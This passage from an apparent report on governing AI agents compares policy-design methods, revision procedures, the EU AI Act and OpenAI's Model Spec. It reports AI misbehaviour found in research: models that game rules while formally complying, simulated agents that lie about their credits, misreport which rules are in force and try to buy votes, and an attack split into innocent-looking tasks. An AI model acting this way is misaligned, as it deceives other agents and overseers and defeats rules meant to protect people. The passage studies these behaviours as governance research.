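Revision tends to make rules longer, and longer instructions might constrain agents without improving their work. *When Agent Governance Helps* (Johnson and Naimi, 2026) tested this on administrative tasks in healthcare. Before each task, the researchers gave the agent a procedure of about 5,200 characters that covered how to plan and check its work and which decisions to leave to people. They measured whether the agent completed the task correctly, not whether the procedure prevented harm, and each agent worked alone.

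The procedure helped some models with *prior authorisation*, which means asking an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. Each figure below is the share of 25 tasks that the model completed correctly at the first attempt:

| Model | Without the procedure | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 20% | 16% |

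On another kind of task, reviewing such requests for the insurer, the procedure made Gemini 3.1 Pro worse on 13 tasks and better on only five.

A much smaller model, Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters, completed two of 20 tasks without the procedure and one with it. It completed four when the researchers replaced the procedure with a one-sentence instruction to check that every change it made had been saved. These numbers are far too small to prove that one sentence works better than a long procedure, but they are a reason to try the short version first.

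Johnson and Naimi think that following a long procedure takes up capacity that a weaker model needs for the task itself. This could explain the result for Qwen3.6, but not why GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, both strong models, gained nothing. The procedure's wording caused some of the trouble. It told agents to drive each case to its correct final status and never to leave a decision blank. When a tool recommended submitting a request that the agent should have stopped, this wording added to the pressure to submit. Telling the agent that it was allowed to overrule the tool changed nothing, because the conflicting instruction was still in place. When the researchers rewrote that instruction so that refusing, asking for more information and referring the case to a person all counted as finishing the job, the agent got the hardest of these cases right.

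Opus 4.8 completed the most prior-authorisation tasks (68%) when each task came with its own description of what complete work should contain, based on the policy for that case and on published standards. With the facts about each case removed, it completed 48%, twice the 24% it completed with no procedure. Johnson and Naimi take the 48% as evidence that the general part of their guidance would carry over to other tasks.

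That conclusion is premature, because the difference between 24% and 48% is six tasks out of 25 and the margins of error overlap. The researchers had also refined their advice by studying failures on the same tasks. They froze the advice before the final run but kept the tasks, so the run had the same weakness as the journeys held back from the motorway simulations. They acknowledge that a trial on new tasks would be a stronger test.

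## Designing rules for situations nobody listed

Designers revise a policy in response to situations that have already come up, in use or in a test. They can also prepare for new situations by choosing a policy that does reasonably well under very different conditions, proving that a rule works for a whole class of situations, writing some rules in broader terms, or telling agents what to do when no rule fits.

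### Three criteria that disagree

Suppose a warehouse needs a policy for robots from several companies. Under policy A, robots that meet agree by radio which of them goes first. Policy B makes every aisle one-way, and policy C makes only the main aisles one-way. The designer imagines three scenarios and scores each policy in each one (the numbers are invented):

| Policy | Quiet day | Busy day | Radio failure | Average | Worst score | Largest regret |
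|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 0 | **6** | 0 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | **5** | 4 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 3 | 5.7 | 3 | **3** |

Write U(π, s) for the score of policy π in scenario s, and p(s) for the probability of that scenario. Three common criteria then give three different answers:

- *Best average:* maximise Σ p(s) × U(π, s). If the scenarios are equally likely, this picks A.
- *Best worst case:* maximise the lowest U(π, s). This picks B, which never scores below 5.
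- *Smallest maximum regret:* regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score that any of the policies gets in the same scenario. In a radio failure, for example, the best score is 5, so C has a regret of 2. This criterion picks C, which is never more than 3 points behind.

Each criterion has a weakness. The average needs probabilities, which the designer may not have. The worst-case criterion ignores everything except the lowest score, so it ranks a policy that scores 1 every day above one that scores 10 every day except for one day a century, when it scores below 1. Regret can depend on options that nobody would choose. If someone proposes a policy D that scores 12 on a busy day and 0 otherwise, A becomes the policy with the smallest maximum regret, even though A, B and C have not changed.

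All three criteria also depend on the list of scenarios. Suppose a shelf falls and blocks an aisle. Under policy B, the robots behind the shelf cannot turn round, so B scores 0, while A and C score 4. B had the best worst case only because nobody had thought of this scenario. If we add it as a fourth, the worst-case criterion picks C.

### Searching thousands of futures

A short list can also be hard to revise. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) describes how the American armed services negotiate a set of planning scenarios. The negotiation is so costly and contentious that nobody wants to change the set afterwards, and any uncertainty outside it is no longer discussed. Popper doesn't think better forecasting would solve this, because prediction fails where planners most need it, in complex systems with many options, where nobody can agree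 on the probabilities.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed an alternative called *robust decision making*. It works roughly like this:

1. The designer picks a candidate policy and lists the quantities they are unsure about, such as the number of robots or how long a blocked aisle takes to clear. Each gets a wide range of possible values.
2. A computer simulates the policy in thousands of combinations of these values and records where the result is unacceptable.
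3. A second program looks for conditions that the failures have in common. One method starts with the full range of every quantity and repeatedly trims off a thin slice, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures.
4. The designer amends the policy to deal with those conditions and runs the simulations again.

Suppose policy B fails in 800 of 10,000 simulated futures. The program might find that 560 of these failures occur in the 700 futures with more than 80 robots and an aisle blocked for over ten minutes. That description covers 70% of the failures, and the policy fails in 80% of the futures that fit it, so it is a good guide to what is going wrong. The designer could let robots reverse out of a blocked aisle, then rerun all 10,000 futures to check that the change doesn't cause new failures.

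The designer doesn't need to know in advance how likely each future is, only to judge afterwards whether the conditions for failure are likely enough to matter. In the table above, if quiet and busy days are equally common, A has a better average than B as long as the radio fails on fewer than 37.5% of days. A warehouse manager who doesn't know the exact failure rate can still be sure that it is lower than that. Regardless of the average, a score of 0 on days when the radio fails is intolerable if it means that robots run into people.

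The method can only vary what the simulator contains. If the simulator has no falling shelves, none of its ten million futures will include one. ACAS X's designers similarly left parallel runways out of their model. Popper warns that this problem gets worse as models grow, because assumptions that modellers stated openly at the start become harder to see over time, even for people who understand the model.

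### Training a policy against an adversary

Futures drawn at random rarely include the most damaging combinations. A designer can instead train the policy against an adversary, a program that changes the simulation to make the policy fail. Unlike the earlier stress tests, which searched for failures in finished rules, this method searches for them during design.

Agrawal, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Design in Agent-Based Simulators using Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies against an adversary in a simulated economy with households, firms, a central bank and a government. Policies from ordinary reinforcement learning became noticeably less effective after small changes to the simulation. The adversarially trained policies held up better, both under the kinds of change they had trained on and under other kinds. The improvement under other kinds of change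 matters more to a designer who cannot list every situation, although the researchers still had to build those changes into their simulation to test them.

An earlier experiment shows how much difference such training can make. Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, trained a simulated tax authority whose score was the economy's productivity multiplied by a measure of equality. The taxpayers were learning programs that worked, traded and tried to maximise their own well-being. Since real taxpayers might respond differently from simulated ones, the researchers applied the worst-case criterion to the responses:

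maximise over tax policies x: the minimum, over plausible responses y, of score(x, y)

The word "plausible" matters. Taxpayers who cared only about hurting the authority could stop working altogether, and then every tax policy would score zero and the authority would learn nothing. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, describe this problem in cooperative tasks, where simple adversarial training gives agents a reason to sabotage themselves, which halts learning. Zhao and colleagues avoid it by having each taxpayer maximise

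(λ × own payoff − authority's score) / (1 + λ)

The taxpayer mostly pursues its own interests when λ is large and mostly tries to hurt the authority when λ is close to zero. The program adjusts λ so that no taxpayer gives up more than a set amount of its own payoff to hurt the authority.

The researchers then tested the tax policies on taxpayers who were more or less averse to risk than those in training, or who behaved more randomly. The last column, the largest regret, compares only these five policies:

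| Tax policy | Same as in training | Much less risk-averse | Less risk-averse | More risk-averse | More random | Much more random | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 326 | 527 | 427 | 162 | 248 | 112 | 119 |
| US federal rates, 2018 | 335 | 637 | 497 | 150 | 270 | 121 | 51 |
| Formula from economic theory | 381 | 597 | 487 | 189 | 265 | 127 | 49 |
| Ordinary training | 386 | 628 | 515 | 123 | 267 | 129 | 66 |
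| Adversarial training | 375 | 646 | 514 | 164 | 266 | 131 | 25 |

Ordinary training produced the best policy for the taxpayers used in training. But when taxpayers were more averse to risk, that policy did worse than having no taxes at all. Adversarial training produced a policy that scored about 3% lower on familiar taxpayers but avoided that failure. Of the five policies, it had the best average, the best worst case and the smallest maximum regret.

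With more risk-averse taxpayers, Zhao and colleagues' policy scored 164 and the formula from economic theory scored 189, a gap much larger than either margin of error. This contradicts their claim that the policy is within the margin of error of the best one for every type of taxpayer. The formula is a useful warning to designers because it is a simple, untrained rule that did nearly as well overall as the policy from ordinary training.

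The unfamiliar taxpayers also lived in the same simulated economy as the familiar ones and differed from them only in their attitude to risk and how randomly they acted. The adversary may not have found the worst response, which Zhao and colleagues explain is NP-hard to find in general. They prove that a good approximation is possible for one class of games, but the program they used replaces part of the proven method with ordinary reinforcement learning.

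### Laws that need no list of scenarios

A designer can sometimes prove that a rule works in every situation of a certain kind without simulating any of them. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) studies *social laws*, restrictions that every programmer obeys and expects the others to obey. Its main example is a set of robots on a square grid, like the aisles of a warehouse. Different people program the robots, and each robot receives new destinations at random times.

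A law that forbids all movement would prevent collisions, but no robot would reach its destination. The simplest useful law makes all the robots move constantly around a single loop that passes through every square. They move at the same speed in the same direction, so they can't collide, even if they can't see one another. But on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, a robot that needs to reach the square just behind it has to travel through 9,998 others first.

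Shoham and Tennenholtz's better law requires robots that can see neighbouring squares. Under this law, a network of one-way main roads covers the grid, with alternate roads running in opposite directions, and the first robot to arrive at a junction has priority. Other rules apply inside the blocks between the roads. The robots still never collide, and their routes are close to the shortest possible. The more familiar rule of giving way to the right would not have been enough, because if four robots reach a junction at the same time from four directions, each waits for the one on its right and none of them ever moves.

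Neither law mentions any particular destination, number of journeys or combination of routes, so the proof covers billions of situations that nobody listed. The proof assumes, for example, that robots move in step and that all of them obey. The fallen shelf would make the first law fail, because the loop needs every square to be clear. A designer who uses a social law therefore lists assumptions instead of scenarios. This is usually better, because the list is much shorter and robots can often check for themselves whether an assumption still holds.

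If several laws work, there is a reason to prefer the one that forbids least. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) point out in *Minimal Social Laws* that fewer restrictions leave an agent freer to change its behaviour when its abilities or goals change, without getting in the way of others.

The guarantee is weaker when actions can go wrong, as when a robot skids. In *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, Fernandez, Probine and colleagues propose a way to compare laws in that case. Let E be the reward an agent could expect under the law if no other agent got in its way. Let α be the share of E that the agent is sure to keep when every agent obeys the law and otherwise plans as if it were alone. The law then guarantees the agent α × E.

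A stricter law often raises α and lowers E. Suppose that at full speed a robot could earn 100 on its own (E = 100) but is sure to keep only half (α = 0.5), which guarantees it 50. A low speed limit might reduce E to 60 but raise α to 1, so the guarantee rises to 60 and the limit is worth having. If α had already been 0.7 without the limit, the guarantee would have been 70 and the limit would be overreach. In simulations by Fernandez and colleagues, a law that made two robots always move slowly helped when they passed each other in opposite lanes and fast moves sometimes went astray. When the robots had to swap corners by moving clockwise, the same law helped on small grids and did harm on larger ones.

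### When some agents disobey

All these guarantees assume that every agent obeys the rules. *Robust Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2008) calls compliance one of the most ignored issues in this field and notes that an agent may disobey by accident, for example because a message failed to arrive. The paper therefore examines how much disobedience a set of rules can tolerate.

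Suppose 100 robots each draw 1 kilowatt while charging, and the circuit can supply 60. A law requires half of them to charge by day and the other half by night. The law still works if any ten robots disobey it, but an eleventh could overload the circuit. By contrast, a rule to keep left on a narrow road fails as soon as one of two approaching drivers ignores it. The reversal rules in TCAS were meant to keep collision avoidance working when one crew disobeys, but they did not prevent the collision at Überlingen.

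Counting agents is too crude if some matter more than others. Ågotnes and colleagues consider three ways to specify the compliance required: naming the agents that must comply, setting the proportion that must comply, or writing a logical formula that can express any mixture of conditions. In the warehouse, the formula might be "the lift controller complies, and so do at least 90 of the 100 robots".

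A designer can also write *contrary-to-duty obligations*, which specify how an agent that has broken one rule must limit the damage. For example, a robot must not enter an occupied junction, but if it does, it must leave by the nearest free exit. *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems* combines such duties with a measure of how serious each violation is, since a law may tolerate ten late deliveries but not one blocked fire exit.

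Deliberate disobedience is harder to plan for, because the agents can turn the rules against one another. In the simulations by Ye and Steinhardt, agents with a narrow kind of bad training discovered how to abuse the enforcement system without being trained to. The design that resisted this best combined evidence from several rounds and made each further loss of reputation larger than the last. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) relied on prevention instead, in a simulated market with mediation between the agents. The strongest attack the researchers found combined bait offers with accusations nobody could disprove. It reduced the agents' gains by 13.3%, and the market recovered afterwards, though attackers with more time might have found a more damaging attack.

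Agents that write their own rules may not prepare for disobedience. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), language-model agents voted on rules for their own group in thirty runs and never proposed a punishment that was costly to impose, although evolutionary searches for rules reliably found such punishments.

### Precise rules and broad standards

A precise rule such as "no faster than 2 metres per second" settles in advance what an agent must do, while a broad *standard* such as "move at a safe speed" leaves part of that decision until somebody applies it to a particular case. A standard gives guidance when a shelf has fallen, the floor is wet or a child has wandered into the warehouse, even if its author thought of none of these situations.

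The legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared rules and standards in 1992 by asking who works out what the law requires, and when. With a rule, lawmakers do this once, before anyone acts. With a standard, people who want to comply must work it out themselves, and a court does so again in every dispute. A rule therefore costs more to write and less to use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it costs £10,000 to find the right speed limit for one type of floor, and £500 each time to judge afterwards whether a robot was moving at a safe speed. The rule is cheaper only if there will be more than 20 cases to judge.

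This favours standards for situations nobody listed, because each such situation is probably rare. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) makes a related argument about AI, that legal standards let people build shared expectations and extend them to new cases. One of its examples is fiduciary duty, the obligation of a trustee or an adviser to act in a client's interests. Language models strengthen the argument for standards because they can apply a standard to thousands of cases for very little money, which lowers the £500 cost.

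One objection to standards is that they replace gaps with ambiguity. In work by He and colleagues, the language models that judged conversations often disagreed about broadly worded rules. Disagreement becomes more likely as the number of agents grows. If each of ten agents independently has a 90% chance of reading a standard in the usual way, the chance that all ten do so is only about 35%. Copies of one model would agree more often, but they would also make the same mistakes.

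How serious it is when agents interpret a rule differently depends on what the rule is for. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road gain nothing from a duty to "pass safely", because they already want to do that and their problem is to predict each other. A precise rule helps them more, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. But two selling agents can interpret a duty not to mislead customers slightly differently without getting in each other's way, and a judge can correct the worse interpretation later.

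Precise rules also become easier to exploit as agents improve. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that in simulated institutions, models trained by reinforcement learning came to defeat the purpose of rules while formally complying with them. The models' tendency to refuse harmful requests and criticise their own plans did not prevent this. An agent that searches for gaps will find more in a list of exact thresholds than in a standard that refers to the purpose of those thresholds.

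Tax law in several countries combines exact rates and thresholds for ordinary cases with a general standard against artificial arrangements that exist mainly to avoid tax. A policy for software agents could likewise use precise rules where cases are common or agents must predict one another, and a standard that applies when an agent follows those rules to a harmful result. The standard would cause less ambiguity than one used alone because it would decide few cases, but honest agents would still be somewhat unsure when it applies.

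### What to do when no rule fits

A designer can also write a *fallback*, a rule for situations that an agent doesn't recognise. The rule can forbid any action that the policy doesn't explicitly allow, or require the agent to pause or refer the question to a person. Each option is sensible for a single agent, but an unusual event often affects many agents at once.

Forbidding any action the rules don't list works where doing nothing is safe. Suppose the purchasing agents at 200 hospitals may order only drugs on an approved list, and a factory fire cuts off the usual antibiotic. A hospital whose agent refuses to order an unlisted substitute can borrow supplies from its neighbours, but not if all 200 agents refuse at once.

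Pausing suits situations that will stay the same while the agent waits. It is useless to an aircraft in flight and dangerous for a car in the fast lane of a motorway. A paused agent can also block others and make them pause. Suppose each robot that stops causes r others to stop, on average. If r is below 1, one pause eventually stops an average of 1/(1 − r) robots in total, which is two if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the stoppage can spread through the whole warehouse. Agents can also end up waiting for one another, like the four robots at the junction. Fernandez and colleagues note that earlier work on social laws risked such deadlocks by making agents wait until an action was possible.

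Referring a question to a person applies human judgement to cases the rules don't cover, but people are slow. If 1,000 agents each refer one question a day and each answer takes five minutes, the answers take 83 hours, or about a working day for ten people. If a single event prompts all 1,000 questions at once, the last agent waits more than eight hours, even with ten people answering. Shoham and Tennenholtz warned in 1995 that a central arbiter could be "deluged by pleas". Overloaded people may start to approve requests without reading them. If the questions are all about the same event, one person can answer them together, though a wrong answer then goes to every agent.

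False alarms add to the staff's workload. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is new, and an agent flags 95% of new situations and 1% of ordinary ones. In a million situations, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 9,999. Fewer than one in a hundred referrals is about a new situation, and staff will soon expect every referral to be a false alarm. If the agent flags fewer situations, it will miss more of the new ones that the fallback was meant to handle.

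Some missed cases never trigger a fallback because the agent detects nothing unusual. For example, a program that sets petrol prices can help keep them high while its market data and decisions look normal. Fallbacks are mainly useful when a policy gives no answer, and much less useful when it gives a wrong answer with no sign of trouble.

Designers can reduce the problems caused by simultaneous fallbacks by making agents respond at different times. If each of the four robots at the junction waits a random whole number of seconds from one to ten, there is an 81% chance that one of them moves before all the others. If there is a tie for first, all four can draw again, and the chance of success within two attempts is 96%.

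Germany had to make a similar change to its solar panels. Its rules required small installations to switch off when the grid frequency rose above 50.2 hertz, a sign that something was wrong. This was harmless while there were few of them. By about 2011, there were so many that on a sunny day they could all have switched off almost at once, removing more than the 3 gigawatts of power that the European grid held in reserve for sudden losses. From 2012, the government required several hundred thousand existing systems to be refitted to switch off at different frequencies.

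## Who may change the rules, and when

No single owner of a German solar panel could have fixed the 50.2 hertz problem, so someone with authority over all the owners had to change the rule. Many groups of agents have no such authority, or have one but don't require anyone to tell it when a rule fails. A policy therefore also needs rules for how it is revised.

### The parts of a revision procedure

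Suppose robots from several companies share a warehouse. The companies' agreement could cover revision like this (the details are invented):

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Incident reports | Each company reports every collision and near miss, with the traces of all the robots involved |
| Review date | The companies review all the rules every March |
| Trigger set in advance | Six near misses in a week force an immediate review |
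| Trial zone | A new rule applies in one wing of the building first |
| Emergency power | The safety manager can suspend a rule for up to 14 days |
| Version record | Every robot logs which version of the rules it is following |
| Named authority | A committee with one vote per company approves permanent changes |

A trigger has to balance false alarms against delay. If near misses occur at random and normally average two a week, a trigger of six a week will cause a false alarm slightly less than once a year. If the true average doubles to four, this trigger will take about five weeks to fire. A trigger of four would fire in about two weeks but cause seven false alarms a year.

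A trial zone should contain all the agents that affect one another. For petrol-pricing software, that means every station in a local market.

An emergency power is safest when it is narrow and expires. Suspending a rule can be quick, as when China suspended its trading-halt rule, but writing a good replacement takes longer. An expiry date stops the emergency measure from becoming permanent by default.

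Investigators need the version record to tell whether a robot broke a rule or followed an older version of the rules that allowed what it did.

### Deciding in advance to learn

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, looked for American regulators who both revised their rules when new knowledge appeared and took steps to produce that knowledge. They called this combination *planned adaptation* and found only a few examples in environmental, health and safety regulation.

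American air-quality standards combine scheduled reviews with research to inform them. The law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits every five years. When the agency set its first limit for very fine particles in 1997, Congress also paid for research into their effects, so that the next review would have better evidence. But a deadline doesn't guarantee a punctual review. The agency finished revising its particle limits in 1987, 1997, 2006 and 2012, with more than five years between revisions.

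Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin describe a more decentralised approach, *experimentalist governance*, in *Learning from Difference* (2008). It has four steps:

1. A central body and local ones agree on broad goals and how to measure progress.
2. The local bodies choose their own ways to reach the goals.
3. In return for this freedom, they report their results and compare them with those of others who tried something different.
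4. Everyone involved periodically revises the goals, measures and procedures.

This suits agents that different organisations control, because it doesn't require the centre to know the best rule. It also produces evidence about several rules at once, which the motorway experiment lacked.

The European Union's water law, one of Sabel and Zeitlin's examples, works roughly this way. Countries choose measures for each river basin and revise their plans every six years. The law set a target of good condition for nearly all waters by 2015, but the European Environment Agency reported in 2018 that only about 40% of surface waters were in good ecological condition. People can learn from such a procedure that a policy is failing and still lack the money or the will to fix it.

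### What Europe's incident reports would cover

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report any *serious incident* the system causes to a national authority within 15 days, or within 10 days if somebody dies and two days if critical infrastructure breaks down. Serious incidents also include breaches of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment. According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), this requirement should help authorities detect risks early and act quickly.

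*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticizes the Commission's draft guidelines for assuming that an incident is a single event caused by one system. One of its counterexamples is a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which the attackers divided the work into tasks that each looked innocent. The paper also objects that the draft gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report.

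The Act's definition is a little broader than the draft they describe. It covers harm that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly", which could include harm through its effect on other systems. But the duty depends on a provider linking the harm to its own system, and a provider that sees only its own agent's traces could honestly fail to find the link.

Separate draft guidelines from May 2026 address part of this problem. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, they treat several AI systems as one if their joint output influences a decision about a person, and do the same for agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A lender couldn't avoid the rules by splitting a loan decision among five agents. But the agents of rival companies serve no common purpose, so the guidelines would probably not group them.

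Fernández Ashman and colleagues also mention German petrol prices, but better guidelines probably wouldn't help in that case. Setting fuel prices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and expensive petrol is not one of the harms that count as a serious incident. To close that gap, the EU would have to amend the Act or use competition law.

The reporting duty also has little to apply to yet. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, the EU has postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The delay gives the Commission time to improve the guidelines, but it also postpones evidence of whether they work.

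The Act contains both halves of planned adaptation. As adopted in 2024, it requires national authorities to pass incident reports to the Commission, which must check every year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing. The Act also uses a computation threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify the riskiest general-purpose models, and Article 51 allows the Commission to change that threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, are therefore wrong about the final law when they criticise the Act for having no provision for updating the threshold.

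The EU has already closed one gap in its AI rules by adding a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The first eight bans took effect in February 2025, and this ninth one follows in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. That is quick for a law covering 27 countries, but slow compared with how fast such software spreads.

### Advice with no power behind it

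Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the first edition of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The voluntary framework advises organisations to limit what agents can do, keep people accountable for them, introduce them gradually and monitor them in use. The authority calls it a living document and invites feedback and case studies, but a company whose agents cause trouble has no duty to send any.

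The Australian report of August 2026 is more useful for finding where a named authority is missing. For each risk, Reid and colleagues identify who could act, or describe the gap if no existing body can. They deliberately make no policy recommendations, so they don't propose who should fill the gaps. When agents share less governance, the available controls depend more on people outside the organisation that deployed them.

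The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, published in September 2026, comes closest to listing the parts of the warehouse agreement. It calls for standard identities for agents, tests of how agents interact, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, incident reports, and incentives such as liability and insurance. Identities could show, for example, which petrol stations use pricing software. Automatic containment is a kind of emergency power that needs careful limits, because a program that shuts agents down can do so by mistake.

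Those five areas would produce much better evidence about failures, but they wouldn't determine who changes the rule in response. That is the harder problem when the agents belong to competitors in different countries.

### OpenAI's Model Spec from 2024 to 2026

A company that writes rules for its own models has fewer such difficulties. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, the specification tested in earlier sections, in May 2024. That draft divided its guidance into objectives, rules and defaults. By February 2025 the document had grown from 10 pages to 63, according to *ChatGPT станет другим*, from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал. It grew partly because OpenAI now wanted it to cover every reason for which a model should refuse a request, as the company's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains.

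OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company revises its Model Spec. Most changes begin with public feedback, problems found during development, changes to other company policies, or new products and abilities. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group from across the company approves the final text. The company wants to revise the document without creating an "unstable moving target". The procedure has something like incident reports and a deciding authority, but no fixed review dates.

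In the same article, OpenAI argues that detailed rules give people outside the company something specific to criticise, which an instruction only to be helpful and safe would not. Some details, however, existed only because earlier models were weak. One required models to show their working before answering a difficult calculation, which later models learned to do without being told. Even a correct rule can become unnecessary, so a review should look for rules to delete as well as cases the rules miss.

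In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It did so because, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI also removed most of the detailed guidance on style. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the company now wants style to depend on each user's language, culture and preferences.

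This change was smaller than it sounds. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator thezvi, compares the two versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. The absolute prohibitions remain, and OpenAI's rules still outrank developers' instructions, which still outrank users'. Principles replaced details mainly where a mistake does little harm.

A shorter document should contain fewer conflicts, since halving the number of rules leaves about a quarter as many pairs that could conflict. But broad principles leave more room for ambiguity. thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what to do in difficult cases. Such examples fall short of the standard the company set in March, when it wrote that good examples should lie close to a difficult boundary.

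The most important change for groups of agents, which got less attention, lets users explicitly override the rule that models must control and communicate the side effects of their actions. OpenAI had previously given this rule the highest level of authority. Claude Opus, which thezvi consulted, thought the change made no practical difference because of what users could already authorise. But an agent's side effects often fall on people other than its user, and those people have no say in whether the user waives the rule.

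Outsiders have some influence on OpenAI's Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, compared their views with the Model Spec and changed some of the rules that respondents disagreed with, but the company chose which changes to accept. It also publishes dated versions of the document and a list of changes, so researchers who find a faulty rule can show exactly which text they tested.

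### Agents that amend their own constitution

Agents could also revise the rules themselves, much faster than any committee. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Emergence World*, using five copies of a simulated town, each with ten language-model agents living in it for 15 days. The agents needed credits to recharge their energy and died if it ran out. Their constitution began with five articles, the first of which declared that the constitution was not final. Any agent could propose an amendment, which passed if 70% of all agents, including the proposer, supported it.

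Claude Sonnet 4.6 controlled all ten agents in one of the towns. They ratified twelve measures on the first simulated day, including a tax on inaction, a reputation system and a requirement that research claims be testable. By the end they had added 32 articles. All of them survived, and none committed theft, assault or arson.

The simulation encouraged the early proposals, although the researchers call them spontaneous. Agents had to maintain their "influence", and they could do so by getting a proposal accepted. The agent that proposed the tax on inaction also had a role description with instructions to push for taxes and to make the economy punish inaction.

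In this town, 98% of votes were in favour, although the agents had instructions not to vote for everything. Akkil and colleagues class anything above 85% as rubber-stamping. But the voting procedure may exaggerate the agreement. A proposal passed automatically once six agents had joined the proposer, so the other three might never have voted. The town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal (332 votes on 58 proposals), which fits this explanation. The procedure also meant that a new law could bind all ten agents before three of them had considered it.

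It is also unclear whether the amendments improved anything. The researchers counted new articles but didn't measure whether agents obeyed them, and no town had a fixed constitution for comparison. In the town run by Gemini 3 Flash, the agents added 12 articles while crime kept rising. The Claude agents told the most confirmed lies despite their many laws. In 18 recorded messages, nearly all from a few episodes, an agent begged for credits while hiding that it had some. The paper is inconsistent about whether the original rules prohibited deception, so these lies could be violations of those rules or evidence of a gap that remained after 32 new articles.

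A fourth finding is that agents sometimes misreported which version of the rules was in force. In a town with a mix of models, one agent announced that Article 15 was in force although the others had rejected it. Thirty-seven hours after a proposal failed, another agent claimed it had passed. The researchers could check these claims because the platform logged every vote, but an agent that trusted the announcements would have followed rules that didn't exist.

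Each result comes from one representative run with fairly cheap models, so a different group of agents might make rules more carefully. But the experiment shows that agents can change rules much faster than people can review them. A human authority that wanted to stay in control could let agents propose amendments at any time, but put each one into effect only after a person had read it.

### When change itself does harm

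Lon Fuller, the critic of Hart who wrote about the sleeping passenger, listed eight ways to fail at making law in *The Morality of Law* (1964). One is to change the rules so often that people can't use them to guide their actions. Frequent changes are a problem for agents too, because even though software can read a new rule in seconds, owners install updates at different times.

Suppose owners take anywhere from 0 to 30 days to install a new version, spread evenly. If a share p of the robots has updated, two robots that meet at random run different versions with probability 2p(1 − p), which averages one third over the 30 days. A sixth of all meetings are then between robots running different versions if a new version comes out every 60 days, but less than 3% are if one comes out each year.

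For many rules this is harmless. If one robot has a speed limit of 2 metres per second and another 1.8, they can still pass safely. But if the rule changes from keeping left to keeping right, a robot following the old rule and one following the new rule could crash whenever they meet. Fuller's objection is therefore strongest for rules that let agents predict one another, and the authority should change those rarely.

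It should also change the rules everywhere at once. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right at 5 a.m. on 3 September 1967, after years of preparation and an overnight ban on most traffic. The engineers who repaired TCAS could not do this, because old and new units had to operate in the same airspace for years.

Legal systems reduce the problem by making some rules harder to change than others. Hart called the rules for changing other rules *rules of change*. In the warehouse, the aim of avoiding collisions could stay fixed, changing the voting procedure could require unanimous consent, and the committee could adjust speed limits every few months. The companies would then know who can change a limit and how much notice they will get, even if they don't know what the next limit will be. In *Emergence World*, by contrast, the constitution set the same 70% threshold for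 every amendment and protected no article from change.

Changes that follow a published formula are even more predictable. When American exchanges began recalculating their trading-halt triggers every quarter, any trader could work out the new numbers in advance, which made them more predictable than the old fixed ones.

An important change in the details can also go unnoticed when the aim stays the same. The Model Spec retained harm minimisation as a value but made its rule on side effects easier to override. An authority that may change only "details" can defeat the aim by choosing them badly, so it should have to explain how each change serves the aim and what evidence supports it.

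*Capture*, in which the people a rule is meant to restrain gain control of it, is harder to prevent. Reuel and Undheim favour frequent revision but list capture among its risks, and they point out that companies with their own interests hold much of the expertise on AI. Each revision gives those companies another chance to weaken a rule. But rules that never change can suit them just as well, since a company that profits from a gap, like the petrol stations, has no reason to ask for a review.

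Agents might also attempt capture. In the *Emergence World* town run by Grok 4.1 Fast, agents made about 25 offers to buy votes. Only two such deals went through across all five towns, and in one the seller returned the credits. More capable agents may be better at keeping their bargains.

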